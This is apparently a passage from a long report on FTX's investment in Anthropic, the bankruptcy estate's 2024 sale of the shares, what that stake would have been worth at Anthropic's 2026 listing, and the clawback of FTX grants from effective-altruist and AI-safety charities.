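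The non-voting terms were probably most useful to Anthropic at this point. Whatever Amodei's reasons for them in 2022, they meant that an outside buyer could not use the estate's stake to influence how the company was run.

For several months the pessimism about the price seemed reasonable. Anthropic's next funding round closed on 30 March 2023 at $11.2261 a share, the same price FTX had paid, so almost five months after the bankruptcy the stake was still worth about $500 million.

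Opinion changed as money poured into AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about three weeks after FTX's crisis began, and investors were soon competing for stakes in the few companies that could build something similar. By autumn 2023 Amazon had agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic was seeking another $2 billion from Google. PYMNTS put its valuation at more than $20 billion, about five times the figure in March. (The price settled a little lower, at $18.1 billion, when Anthropic completed its next round early in 2024.)

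In October 2023, as Bankman-Fried's trial began, The Information published an article headlined "Can AI Save Crypto Investors?" It observed that FTX's venture investments, which had seemed an embarrassment when the exchange failed, might now help repay creditors in full. Anthropic had become more valuable, and FTX's customers now had an interest in its success, but nobody had learned anything new about how the company came to accept the money.

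### The sale

In February 2024 the estate asked the bankruptcy court for permission to restart its sale of the shares, and the judge agreed the same month. Axios' *FTX seeks permission to restart Anthropic stake sale* (2024) called the shares the crown jewel of the fallen company.

Rajesh cites a CNBC report that Anthropic was considering a list of potential buyers for the stake made up of sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of governments, and that it had privately ruled out Saudi Arabia. Anthropic was therefore vetting buyers for more than their ability to pay. The shares carried no votes, which limited what any buyer could do with them, so its concern was probably its reputation or national security.

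The estate sold about 29.5 million shares in March for $884 million and the remaining 15 million or so in May and June for a little over $450 million, according to *FTX продала акции Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian financial site Minfin. The buyers included the trading firm Jane Street, the investment firm G Squared and funds linked to Abu Dhabi.

Both sales were at about $30 a share, almost exactly the $30.0045 that most investors had paid Anthropic in the round it completed a few weeks before the first sale. The estate got the full market price for a very large block of shares in a private company, even though buyers often demand a discount from a bankrupt seller because they know it has to sell. It received 2.7 times what FTX had paid.

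Minfin notes that the sale was considered a success at the time. In October 2024 the court approved a plan to pay creditors between $14.7 billion and $16.5 billion, enough to give most customers at least 118 per cent of their approved claims. The Anthropic shares supplied 8 or 9 per cent of that money, which was a real help to customers.

Not all customers felt they had been fully repaid. The plan fixed each claim at the dollar value of the customer's holdings on the day FTX failed, when crypto prices were low. Someone with one bitcoin on the exchange got what it was worth in November 2022, plus interest, and missed the later rise. An asset that had gained value since the bankruptcy was an obvious place for these customers to look for more money.

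### What the criminal courts made of the profit

Judge Kaplan barred any mention to the trial jury of what the Anthropic stake was worth. According to PYMNTS, he reasoned that the case was about where Bankman-Fried got the money for his bets, not whether they had paid off. At sentencing in March 2024, the month the estate began selling the stake, Kaplan compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and bets it successfully. The thief's victims never agreed to the bet, and they would have borne any loss.

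The appeals court took the same view in June 2026. The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026) explains that the three judges relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court ruling that a person can commit wire fraud without intending to leave the victim poorer overall. Under that ruling, a contractor who lies to win a job is guilty even if he does the work well.

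Bankman-Fried petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 September 2026, through the Stanford law professor Jeffrey Fisher, and cited the Anthropic investment. The petition argues that FTX and Alameda were short of cash but always had more than enough assets to repay customers, who have since got their money back with interest. It also argues that the trial was lopsided, because prosecutors could suggest that customers had suffered huge losses while the defence could not show that the estate had repaid them. Finally, it argues that the order to forfeit $11 billion is a "crushing fine" that breaks the constitutional ban on excessive fines (Varona, 2026, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*).

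The complaint about lopsidedness is the stronger of the two arguments about evidence, because it is odd to let one side talk about losses if they are legally irrelevant. The claim that there were always enough assets is much weaker, at least as it applies to the Anthropic shares. Customers' accounts were short by about $8 billion in November 2022. The shares would have covered a sixteenth of that at the price FTX had paid, which was still the price the following March, and only a sixth at the 2024 sale price. Shares in a private company also take months to sell, and customers wanted their deposits that week, so the investment's later success is irrelevant to whether FTX could pay them.

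The Supreme Court receives several thousand such petitions a year, accepts very few, and can refuse them without hearing arguments, according to Exame's *Magnata fundador da FTX pede que Suprema Corte dos EUA revise sua* (2026). The Block expected the Court to decide before the end of 2026. Press coverage in the week of Anthropic's listing mentioned the petition but reported no decision.

### The listing and the $43 billion

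Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026), and raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reported that the listing brought many early investors gains of several billion dollars. FTX would have been one of those investors if it had kept its stake.

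Estimates of what the estate gave up range from $35 billion to almost $50 billion. Head Topics used the lowest figure, which was based on the $1.4 trillion valuation expected for Anthropic in the days before trading began. Minfin cites two higher estimates from the crypto news site Decrypt, $43.28 billion at the first day's closing price and $49.66 billion at the opening price. Readers can check all of these estimates against the number of shares FTX bought.

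Decrypt's totals imply a holding of 445.4 million shares. That is ten times the number $500 million would have bought in 2022, so the calculation depends on Anthropic having later split each share into ten. Such a split would not change the total value of the holding, because each new share would be worth a tenth as much as an old one.

| Date | Price of a share | FTX's shares | Value | Source of the price |
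|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022, FTX's purchase | $11.23 | 44.5 million | $500 million | Notice |
| March 2023, next funding round | $11.23 | 44.5 million | $500 million | Notice |
| March to June 2024, the estate's sales | about $30 | 44.5 million | $1.34 billion | Minfin |
| 19 November 2026, offer price | $83.00 | 445 million | $37.0 billion | The National |
| 19 November 2026, opening price | $111.50 | 445 million | $49.7 billion | The National |
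| 19 November 2026, close | $97.17 | 445 million | $43.3 billion | The National |
| 20 November 2026, close | $88.30 | 445 million | $39.3 billion | The Business Times |

A second calculation gives a similar answer. The National valued Anthropic at $1.75 trillion "fully diluted" at the first day's close, which includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued. That implies about 18 billion shares, and 445 million shares would be 2.5 per cent of that total. The $35 billion estimate is also 2.5 per cent of the $1.4 trillion it was based on.

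Decrypt's calculation does not need to account for dilution from later funding rounds, although Minfin cautions that it leaves this out. Dilution reduced the percentage of Anthropic that the shares represented, not the number of shares, and the market price already reflects every new share the company issued. A correction would be necessary only when applying the old 7.84 per cent to the 2026 valuation, which gives about $137 billion, more than three times the correct figure.

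Minfin's other cautions are sound. The estate might have owed tax on the gain, and early shareholders usually have to wait before they can sell after a listing. The research firm PitchBook expected Anthropic to release such locked-up shares in stages in 2027, the weakest year in its forecast. The estate would also have been selling almost half as many shares as Anthropic sold in its offering, which would probably have pushed the price down. Even without such a sale, the price fell 9.1 per cent on the second day of trading, The Business Times' *Anthropic slides 9.1% to shrink IPO gain as AI trade unravels* reported. That fall took about $4 billion off the hypothetical stake. The $43 billion is a fair measure of how far Anthropic's shares had risen, but the estate could not have counted on collecting it.

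In 2022, Amodei and his colleagues might have had to defend taking $500 million from a man who turned out to be stealing. With figures this large in the headlines in 2026, the criticism shifted to John Ray, who had sold the shares. Anthropic still faced protests in New York and at its headquarters. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* describes them, along with an open letter that condemned the company's "reckless attempt to amass power". These critics objected to the technology and to what they saw as broken safety commitments, and the newspaper's account of their complaints does not mention the source of Anthropic's early money.

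The rise in the share price has no bearing on whether Anthropic checked its investor properly in 2021 or 2022, and judging the checks by it would be outcome bias. But it made the question less pressing, because FTX's customers had recovered more than the $500 million through the estate, and it was hard to identify anyone who was worse off because Anthropic took the money. If Anthropic had failed in 2023, customers would have lost the whole sum, and Amodei would probably have faced much harder questions about the same decision and red flags.

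If the FTX estate had kept its Anthropic shares, the gain would have belonged to the estate, and Bankman-Fried would still have been in prison with an $11 billion forfeiture order against him. Even so, some of the coverage presented him as having missed a fortune, and he told his interviewer that he had spent a fair bit of time thinking about it.

### Did the estate sell too early?

Before FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares, there was intense debate about them in the Delaware bankruptcy court, where some customers wanted the estate to hold them for longer. The price later rose, as those customers had expected. Sunil Kavuri, a customer who spoke at Bankman-Fried's sentencing, now says he foresaw that the shares would be among the most valuable things FTX owned. That is easy to say in retrospect, but the customers' complaint isn't only hindsight, because the wider disagreement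 began before the sale.

Ray had also given the customers reason to doubt his judgement. He reportedly dismissed Anthropic as "just a bunch of people with an idea. Nothing." He was badly wrong about the price, but his remark was a more reasonable description of the evidence FTX had when it invested. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive and one of Anthropic's first investors, told Big Technology that investors at that stage had essentially no data on revenue, market or product, and had to judge the people. Schmidt backed Amodei on that basis, while Ray, whose job was to turn assets into cash, gave the people no credit. By the time Ray sold, however, Amazon had invested and the estate had a market price to use, so his opinion of the company probably cost the customers little.

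Ray said he was proud of his team's work and that Bankman-Fried's complaints ignored his misappropriation of customers' money and his gambling with it. This is a good reply to Bankman-Fried, but it doesn't answer Kavuri, who had not stolen anything. The better defence is that an estate has to recover money efficiently for people who have already waited a long time. The estate's managers argued for turning volatile investments into cash. Keeping the shares in the hope that they would rise would have meant betting money owed to customers, many of whom needed it, on a single young company.

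The timing of Anthropic's rise in value supports the estate's decision to sell. In July 2025, a year after the last sale, Anthropic was worth about $61 billion, roughly 3.4 times its value in early 2024. The estate's shares would then have been worth at most $4.5 billion. More than nine-tenths of the gain that people now regret missing came after that date, and the estate would have had to turn down a profit of $3 billion as late as mid-2025 to get it. Waiting also cost money, because an estate that stays open longer has to pay its lawyers for longer. Court-approved fees and expenses in the bankruptcy were close to $1 billion by early 2025, according to Bloomberg Law figures cited by Minfin.

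The 2024 price is the strongest argument in the estate's favour. Professional investors with access to Anthropic were paying $30 a share, and anyone who believed the shares were worth several times that could have offered Ray more. The estate could not reasonably have based its plans on a valuation that the market did not reach for another two years.

The estate had options between selling all its Anthropic shares and selling none. Keeping a tenth would have delayed about $134 million of the repayments, less than 1 per cent of what the plan paid out, and that tenth would have been worth about $4.3 billion at the first day's close. The estate might also have offered shares instead of cash to customers who wanted them, though limits on who could own the company's shares might have ruled that out. Either course would have let people like Kavuri take the risk without forcing it on everyone else.

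Even then, customers might not have received the extra billions. Their claims were fixed in dollars at November 2022 values, and the plan already paid most of them in full with interest. FTX had other claimants, including the investors Bankman-Fried had defrauded, and the court would have had to decide who was entitled to a surplus larger than everything the estate had planned to repay.

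## What did the courts, the regulator and the hired law firm examine?

The criminal courts dealt only with what Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had done. Three other inquiries concerned the organisations that took his money. The FTX estate, working through the federal bankruptcy court in Delaware, examined how much it could recover. The Charity Commission examined whether EV's British charity had protected its funds and managed conflicts of interest. Mintz, a law firm that EV hired, investigated EV's relationship with FTX and reported on whether anyone at EV had known of the fraud. As far as the public record shows, nobody asked any of the three to assess whether taking the money had been reasonable.

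### How an estate takes back a gift

Section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets an estate recover certain payments that a company made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy. The estate can show either that the company meant to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors, or that it was insolvent and got less than fair value for its money. The second test doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, and a gift from an insolvent company meets it almost by definition because the company gets nothing in return. The estate can also use state laws, which often cover payments made up to about four years earlier.

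To use this defence, a recipient must have acted in good faith and given FTX something of value. Someone who sold FTX computers in good faith at a fair price could keep the payment. A charity that spent its grant on research gave value to the researchers, and perhaps to the public, but not to FTX. Even an innocent charity may therefore have to repay a grant it has already spent.

Congress tried to protect charities with the Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998, but the Act covers gifts from individuals, not from companies or foundations. It also gives no protection if the donor intended to defraud creditors. Charities that took money from Bernard Madoff or Tom Petters, who both ran large Ponzi schemes, had the same difficulty.

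Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit the estate sued, called this part of bankruptcy law "kind of broken". He said that several judges had reluctantly ruled against charities and had asked for the law to change. Another participant in the same online discussion doubted that a modest reform would have helped Lightcone, which had received all its FTX money within about seven months. If the law protected gifts that recent, a failing company could give away its remaining cash and leave its creditors with nothing. He also pointed out that a charity gets some use from a donation, while the victims get none. He was inclined to give large gifts strong protection only if the donor company had an acceptable, comprehensive audit.

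A rule like that would give charities a legal reason to vet corporate donors. Under current law, a charity that had spent months investigating FTX would usually owe as much as one that had asked no questions, so the bankruptcy court had little reason to consider how well anyone had vetted FTX.

### The estate's claims on charities

In March 2024 the bankruptcy court appointed an independent examiner to review the investigations into FTX. *FTX Examiner Report*, a forum post on behalf of Open Philanthropy's in-house lawyers, quotes what the examiner found about donations. FTX's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable gifts. They pursued the largest first and worked down, and decided that recovering the smallest would cost more than it would bring in. By then they had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing any of them. The post does not give the cut-off for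 a small gift, and many people with grants under $50,000 had received letters asking for the money back.

In October 2023, the estate asked the court for permission to subpoena the Center for AI Safety over the $6.5 million the centre had received in 2022. A subpoena compels someone to produce documents or testimony, and an estate can seek one before suing anyone, to find out where money went and whether it has a claim. The outcome of the request is unclear. It may have led to a quiet repayment, as many of the estate's claims on charities did, but that is a guess.

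EV repaid much more. Its British and American charities together paid the estate $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate*. The American charity's share was about $22.5 million, most of which FTX had given for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview. In return, the estate dropped its claim to about $2.7 million that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019.

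*Habryka's Quick takes* pointed out the court filing, and one commenter there explained the likely reasoning behind the settlement. EV probably had no workable defence for the 2022 money. The 2018 payments were more than four years old when FTX filed for bankruptcy, and it would have been harder to show that Alameda was already insolvent when it made them. The agreement also released EV's American charity from any duty to hand over documents to the estate, although the estate could still ask the British one. The commenter thought it very unlikely that EV had settled for that reason. Even so, the settlement made it less likely that a lawsuit would put internal emails about Bankman-Fried into the court record.

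Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying for the settlement. EV said only that the money had either come from FTX originally or been set aside with the agreement of the donor who gave it, and that no new donations would go toward the settlement.

Lightcone had no such backing. It runs LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers publish. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) dates the estate's suit to 13 May 2024 and lists Lightcone and the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, among the defendants. The estate wanted back about $5 million that FTX had paid between March and October 2022.

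Habryka said that by the time the fraud came to light, Lightcone had spent the money or committed it in contracts, and that it was in debt until about the third quarter of 2023. He asked Lightcone's two largest funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for money to repay FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy refused, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts. He left some of the estate's messages unanswered because every lawyer he interviewed advised him to wait. He later thought that advice was "kind of a mistake" and that following a lawyer's advice is generally a poor excuse for behaving badly.

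Part of the dispute concerned a deposit held by an escrow company, which keeps money for the parties to a sale. The company was due to return the deposit in early November 2022. It tried to reach North Dimension Inc., an Alameda subsidiary, at its usual address, but FTX was collapsing and nobody replied. After several weeks, the escrow company asked Lightcone how to return the money. The Charity Commission lists payment through an unfamiliar company as a warning sign.

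Lightcone settled. According to its fundraising appeal, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, it returned about half of what it had received from the Future Fund and spent another 15 per cent on lawyers. Jaan Tallinn and an organisation called SFC provided $1.7 million towards the settlement, mostly as an advance. Tallinn expects to give Lightcone only half of what his grant programme recommends until he has withheld a total of $1.29 million.

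Charities outside AI safety received similar demands. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford University, where Bankman-Fried's parents taught law, would return all its FTX gifts after talks with the estate's lawyers. GiveWell, which directs donations to global health charities, had received its FTX money through the New Ventures Fund and had already passed it on. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the fund each repay half, less their costs. GiveWell agreed, partly to protect the charities that had received the money.

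| Recipient | Received from FTX | Repaid | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures, both charities | $26.8 million in 2022 | all of it | settlement |
| Lightcone and the Center for Applied Rationality | about $5 million | about half | settlement after a lawsuit |
| Stanford University | about $5.5 million | all of it | talks with the estate |
| GiveWell | $1.5 million, through another fund | $625,000 | settlement |
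| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million | all of it, less costs | offered in 2022 |

The share each recipient repaid is a poor guide to how carefully it had vetted FTX. EV repaid everything and Lightcone about half, but Lightcone had already spent its money, had no large donor willing to cover the claim, and went through a lawsuit. GiveWell repaid less than half because another organisation owed the rest.

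### Returning money without a demand

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered to return its $1.25 million FTX grant soon after the bankruptcy. ARC said in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it would set the money aside until it knew how to return it responsibly. It acknowledged that the decision was easy because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were ready to replace the funding. By 2024 it had paid the estate. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university research on catastrophic risks, also returned all its FTX money, according to *BERI returns all FTX funds*. It did so through a settlement, so it may have been responding to a demand.

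Individuals could find it harder to give money back. Elizabeth, a freelance researcher and blogger, had spent about four-fifths of two FTX grants worth $33,000 when the exchange failed. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow's Mite*, she writes that she spent months emailing an address the estate had set up for returning money and got no reply. She decided that if the estate kept ignoring her, she would give the remainder to Feeding America, a hunger charity, partly because FTX had shown little interest in poverty in the United States.

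She argued that people should keep what they earned or spent in good faith and give up the rest. She thought that some of the FTX executives had stolen partly to pay for projects they believed in, and that spending the leftover money on those projects would reward the theft. She also described a warning sign she had ignored. FTX had told her she didn't need to pay tax on the grants, and she had put this down to the usual disorganisation of effective altruist groups.

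By the time she wrote, the estate could no longer sue her. It had two years from the bankruptcy to bring new claims, and apparently let the deadline pass in November 2024 without asking for more time. After that, American recipients were probably safe unless the estate had already sued them or they had agreed to extend the deadline. A letter demanding repayment did not extend it. Recipients in other countries may be exposed for longer under local law. One in New Zealand counted on a six-year limit there, but doubted that the estate's American lawyers would hire a New Zealand firm to recover a small grant.

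### The Charity Commission's inquiry

EV's British charity reported itself to the Charity Commission on 19 November 2022, eight days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. At the time, it held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and related companies. Two of its trustees had ties to FTX, one as chief executive of the FTX Foundation and the other as an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The Commission did not name them, but the descriptions fit Beckstead and MacAskill.

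The Commission opened a formal inquiry on 19 December. It examined the risk to the charity's assets, whether the trustees were meeting their legal duty to protect those assets, and how they ran the charity, including their relationships with funders. Unlike a private law firm, the Commission could compel trustees and outsiders to hand over information and documents, and it did so several times.

The Charity Commission concluded in its May 2024 report that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" once FTX failed. They kept the two trustees with conflicts of interest out of discussions about the bankruptcy and set the FTX money aside. They also obtained a "defence against money laundering" from the National Crime Agency, which protects someone who needs to handle money they suspect is criminal. They later repaid the FTX estate $4,246,503.16 on the advice of independent lawyers. That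 was close to the amount they had set aside, so the British charity seems to have been able to make the repayment mostly from the FTX money it still held.

The Commission was more critical of how the charity was run before the collapse. The charity's governing document had rules on conflicts of interest, but nobody had trained the trustees or staff to recognise or report them. New trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts until October 2022, a month before FTX failed. It wasn't always clear whether the two trustees with FTX ties were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation. The charity also had financial policies that it did not follow or regularly review as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

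Even so, the Commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over FTX's gifts, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. This clears the trustees of the more serious charge, but some uncertainty remains because a charity with no formal process for identifying conflicts will keep few records of them. A trustee who is unsure which organisation he is acting for may also not notice when their interests diverge. The Commission could fill some of these gaps with documents from third parties. Both men resigned from the board during the inquiry.

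The Charity Commission (2024) said in a press release that it had wanted to ensure EV "had protected itself against financial or reputational damage" after FTX collapsed. Its remit covered relationships with funders, which could include how EV came to accept FTX's money, but the published findings don't discuss this. This omission is odd given the Commission's own guidance on large gifts. A finding on whether EV had made the outside check its rules required would have been useful to every charity that took money from newly rich donors.

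The Commission also had authority over only the British charity. More than four-fifths of the FTX money that EV repaid had gone to its American sister charity, and no American regulator is known to have conducted a similar inquiry.

### The Mintz investigation

Mintz could not compel anyone to speak, but its client cooperated. It conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. Zachary Robinson, then interim chief executive of EV's American charity, announced the result and the settlement that December. Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at EV, including staff, project leaders and trustees, had known about the criminal fraud.

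Mintz's finding deserves some weight, because a plan to conceal a fraud of this size would probably have left traces in so many messages. But few of the movement's critics had claimed that its leaders knew about the theft. TIME's sources said that the leaders had ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried's honesty, and Mintz's finding does not show whether they did.

Mintz had far more material than TIME, but EV did not publish a report from the investigation, and the public got only one conclusion from it. Robinson said that more detail could reveal what people had told Mintz in confidence, and could waive legal privilege, which lets a client keep communications with its lawyers out of court. Those are ordinary reasons for a charity, especially one that had just settled an expensive claim. But without a report, outsiders can't check whom Mintz interviewed, what it asked them or what the documents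 showed about the 2018 warnings.

The scope of the investigation is uncertain too. MacAskill and Robinson both described it as an inquiry into the charity's relationship with FTX. Some members of the movement believed that EV had asked Mintz only to establish whether anyone had known about a crime. The published result fits that narrower task, but Mintz may have told EV much more in private. Robinson accepted that knowledge of a crime was not the only concern and promised to share other lessons. EV later published an account of how it had changed its donor checks and finances, with little about how its leaders had judged Bankman-Fried.

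### The call for a public inquiry

Rebecca Kagan resigned from EV's board in 2023 and publicly explained why the following year, citing "extensive and significant mistakes made which have not been addressed". In her view, some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person and tied the movement to FTX, then shown no interest in reform or investigation after the fraud came out. She wanted outsiders to investigate and publish their findings.

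Kagan saw EV's response to the collapse as a board member, which gives her criticism weight, but she did not say which leaders or warnings she meant. Ozzie Gooen, who had spoken to some of the people involved, had the impression that few other board members and executives shared her views. He guessed that most of those who left the board were worn out by months of stress.

Robinson replied that he had contacted Kagan and that dealing with questions about FTX was a priority. He had recently become head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, was starting a six-week break, and wanted to wait until he could respond thoroughly. He had also told The Washington Post that the organisation had reformed its governance by replacing leaders on its board and staff, but Kagan had left that board because she thought it was failing to reform. Another critic said he had repeatedly asked whether anyone in the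 leadership had lost a job over FTX and had not heard of anyone who had.

In July 2024 the pseudonymous critic who had questioned EV's donor checks set out at length what an inquiry should cover. The critic thought it very unlikely that any leader knew of the fraud or should have predicted it, but wanted an account of the leaders' judgement. This included who had seen the warning in their Slack channel, whether anyone had acted on it, and what checks Beckstead had made before he set up the Future Fund.

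The critic also listed basic facts that the organisations had barely mentioned. Before he founded Alameda, Bankman-Fried was one of the four largest donors to 80,000 Hours and had given at least a tenth of the money it raised in its first six years. He had also worked for about two months as the Centre for Effective Altruism's director of development. Neither connection was improper, but both might have made leaders slower to believe what his former colleagues said about him.

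The main argument against an inquiry was that it would achieve little. One effective altruist compared the movement to a bank whose only protection against fraud was the hope that its executives would hear rumours. He wouldn't advise such a bank to listen to rumours more carefully after a robbery, and he doubted that an inquiry into who had heard what about Bankman-Fried would produce better advice. He thought the larger obstacles were that few people in the movement understood how to prevent fraud and that nobody had formal authority to manage its risks.

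Others objected to the word "rumour", because people who had worked with Bankman-Fried said they had seen his conduct themselves. An inquiry could also show whether any leader had doubted his honesty but backed him anyway because the money was so useful. If that leader still held power in the movement, this would be worth knowing even if it didn't help detect the next fraud. The sceptic had a good case that better gossip would not have exposed FTX, but Kagan and the pseudonymous critic wanted to know how leaders had used the information they had, which an inquiry could have established.

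A serious investigation would also have been hard to fund because, as Gooen observed, the movement had no strong source of funding besides Open Philanthropy. An inquiry paid for by Open Philanthropy would have had to examine people close to Open Philanthropy itself, including Beckstead and Karnofsky. No independent inquiry with published findings appears to have taken place since.

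## Which comparable decisions received little attention?

After FTX failed, critics examined some decisions made by people in and around AI safety, but other decisions raised the same questions about money and trust. This section counts a decision as neglected if it resembled one that critics examined, its main facts are now public, and few articles discussed in any depth whether it was sound.

The last condition is the hardest to apply, because failing to find an article doesn't prove that nobody wrote one. Some reporting is behind paywalls, and effective altruists do much of their arguing in private. The table lists five candidates, some of which received more scrutiny than it first appears.

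| Decision | Date | Sum | Examined decision it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending to Alameda | January 2018 | about $116 million | Vouching for Bankman-Fried |
| The smaller purchases of Series B shares | April 2022 | about $80 million | FTX's purchase in the same round |
| Taking Vitalik Buterin's gifts of crypto | 2021 | depended on the coins' price | Taking grants from a crypto donor |
| Hiring and expanding on promised grants | 2022 | unknown | Relying on one new donor |
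| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI | March 2017 | $30 million | Future Fund grants to groups its advisers had ties to |

### The loans that started Alameda

Alameda started in the autumn of 2017 with $500,000. The following January, two wealthy effective altruists lent it money at 43 per cent interest. Jaan Tallinn lent about $110 million in the cryptocurrency Ether, and Luke Ding, a former currency trader, lent $6 million, according to Semafor's *Charity-linked money launched Sam Bankman-Fried’s empire* (2022). TIME writes that Ding "invested" his share, but takes its figures from Semafor, which calls it a loan. If the rate was annual, the interest came to about $4 million a month, roughly what the whole firm had been earning.

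Alameda lost about $20 million within a month of getting the money. Semafor's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s hedge fund was always a disaster* (2022) itemises the losses from documents that Bankman-Fried compiled that spring:

- $2.5 million went in converting Tallinn's Ether to cash, because the price fell during the sale and Alameda had not hedged properly.
- Alameda misplaced $10 million of coins while moving them between exchanges. It had no system for noticing that a transfer had failed to arrive, and by the time it recovered the coins they had lost at least $3 million in value.
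- A bet against bitcoin cost another $3 million.
- The lenders' terms cost $9 million in interest and a $2.2 million upfront fee to Tallinn, which together made up more than half of the total.

Bankman-Fried wrote that the interest was "a small price to pay" in a market where it was easy to make 1 per cent a day.

On 22 March Ding went to Alameda's offices in Berkeley and told Bankman-Fried that he and Tallinn were calling in most of their loans. Alameda could not pay the interest it owed. The lenders took back about 80 per cent of their money and accepted a lower rate on the rest. Tallinn later said he recalled the loans mainly because Bankman-Fried seemed to have found other financing, but a borrower with plenty of new money would normally have paid the interest. Since Tallinn said "mainly", he could have had other reasons too, and Ding may have handled the negotiation and known more than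 he did about the firm's condition.

The lenders have a reasonable defence, since they charged a rate that reflected a high risk, noticed trouble within about two months and got most of their money out, which is better than Sequoia managed four years later. But they lent a fortune to a firm that was only a few months old and had no reliable way to track its own coins. Investors from outside the movement had the chance to invest and declined. *Early Alameda*, a book chapter on the firm's first months, describes how Juan Benet, the creator of the data-storage network Filecoin, helped gather some of San Francisco's leading crypto people that January to talk about investing. Semafor reports that crypto investors outside effective altruism did not take the pitch seriously.

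TIME's sources said that without donors from the movement, Alameda would have needed months to raise anything near this amount and would never have got such favourable terms. A loan at 43 per cent does not seem favourable, unless the lenders asked for little security or control. But the sources were mainly arguing that the loan was possible because the people involved belonged to the same movement, and the same kind of trust later led people to vouch for Bankman-Fried.

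Both Semafor articles appeared in the second week of December 2022, and both noted that Bankman-Fried was an investor in Semafor. The first cited the loans as evidence that effective altruism had created Bankman-Fried, and the second cited them as evidence that Alameda had been badly run from the start. TIME gave the loans one paragraph in a long investigation of the movement's leaders. None of the three articles covers what Tallinn and Ding checked before they lent, or whom they told when they pulled out. Whom they told matters more, because MacAskill has recalled relying on an Alameda investor's opinion when he wondered whether Bankman-Fried should stay on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

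Reporters probably passed over the lenders because the lenders had risked their own money and recovered most of it. By December 2022, FTX also owed money to about a million people and companies, who were more newsworthy than two rich lenders who had pulled out in 2018.

### The smaller investors in Anthropic's Series B

Tallinn also invested alongside Bankman-Fried in Anthropic's Series B. The other co-investors Anthropic named in its announcement were Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh, Jim McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. These five and any unnamed investors supplied the roughly $80 million that didn't come from FTX.

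Of the six named backers, only McClave had no known connection to Bankman-Fried's companies. Ellison and Singh worked for him, Tallinn had lent to Alameda, and much of the Center for Emerging Risk Research's wealth came from FTX's own token. If Anthropic had asked its other investors for a second opinion on Bankman-Fried, it would mostly have heard from people who had worked or done business with him. However, some of these investors had their own reasons to invest. Tallinn had led Anthropic's first round the year before, and Anthropic listed McClave and the Center among that round's other investors.

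The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019, funds work on AI and on preventing conflict. It became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had about $200 million in assets, according to an edit history on the EA Forum. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures and gave away about $30 million in 2025, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, which lists Anthropic's first two funding rounds among the nonprofit's past investments.

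One of its founders, Ruairi Donnelly, was among Alameda's first employees and became FTX's chief of staff in 2019. *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, an American Bankruptcy Institute summary of a Wall Street Journal report, explains how the charity got its tokens. FTX let early staff buy FTT at 5 cents each, weeks before public trading opened at $1. Donnelly asked FTX to convert $562,000 of his salary into about 11.2 million FTT and send them to the charity as a grant.

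The charity made about $150 million from FTT, and about $30 million of that was stuck in its FTX account when the exchange failed, according to CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec's charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds*. The article implies that the charity sold at $1, but making $150 million from 11.2 million tokens would require an average price of about $13. The charity must have held many of the tokens until the price had risen much further, or received other tokens.

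Donnelly's lawyer, Jason Halperin, said that his client had done nothing wrong, that nobody had accused him of misconduct, and that the tokens replaced unpaid wages and had never been FTX's funds. Halperin's firm, Mintz, reposted his comments under the headline *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*. The bankruptcy institute's headline has "insider" instead of "employee". EV had hired Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. A law firm may act for two such clients if their interests don't conflict, and there is no sign that they did. But Donnelly had been at Alameda early on and could have been a useful witness, and EV has never published a list of the people Mintz interviewed.

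The wages argument is a good answer to the charge that the charity took FTX's money, but it doesn't settle where the tokens' value came from, since the people who bought them from the charity were paying for a stake in FTX's reputation. Some of the money probably reached AI safety well before the Future Fund existed. In May 2021, the charity committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate. Published totals of FTX's giving exclude this commitment, which is reasonable because the charity was a separate body.

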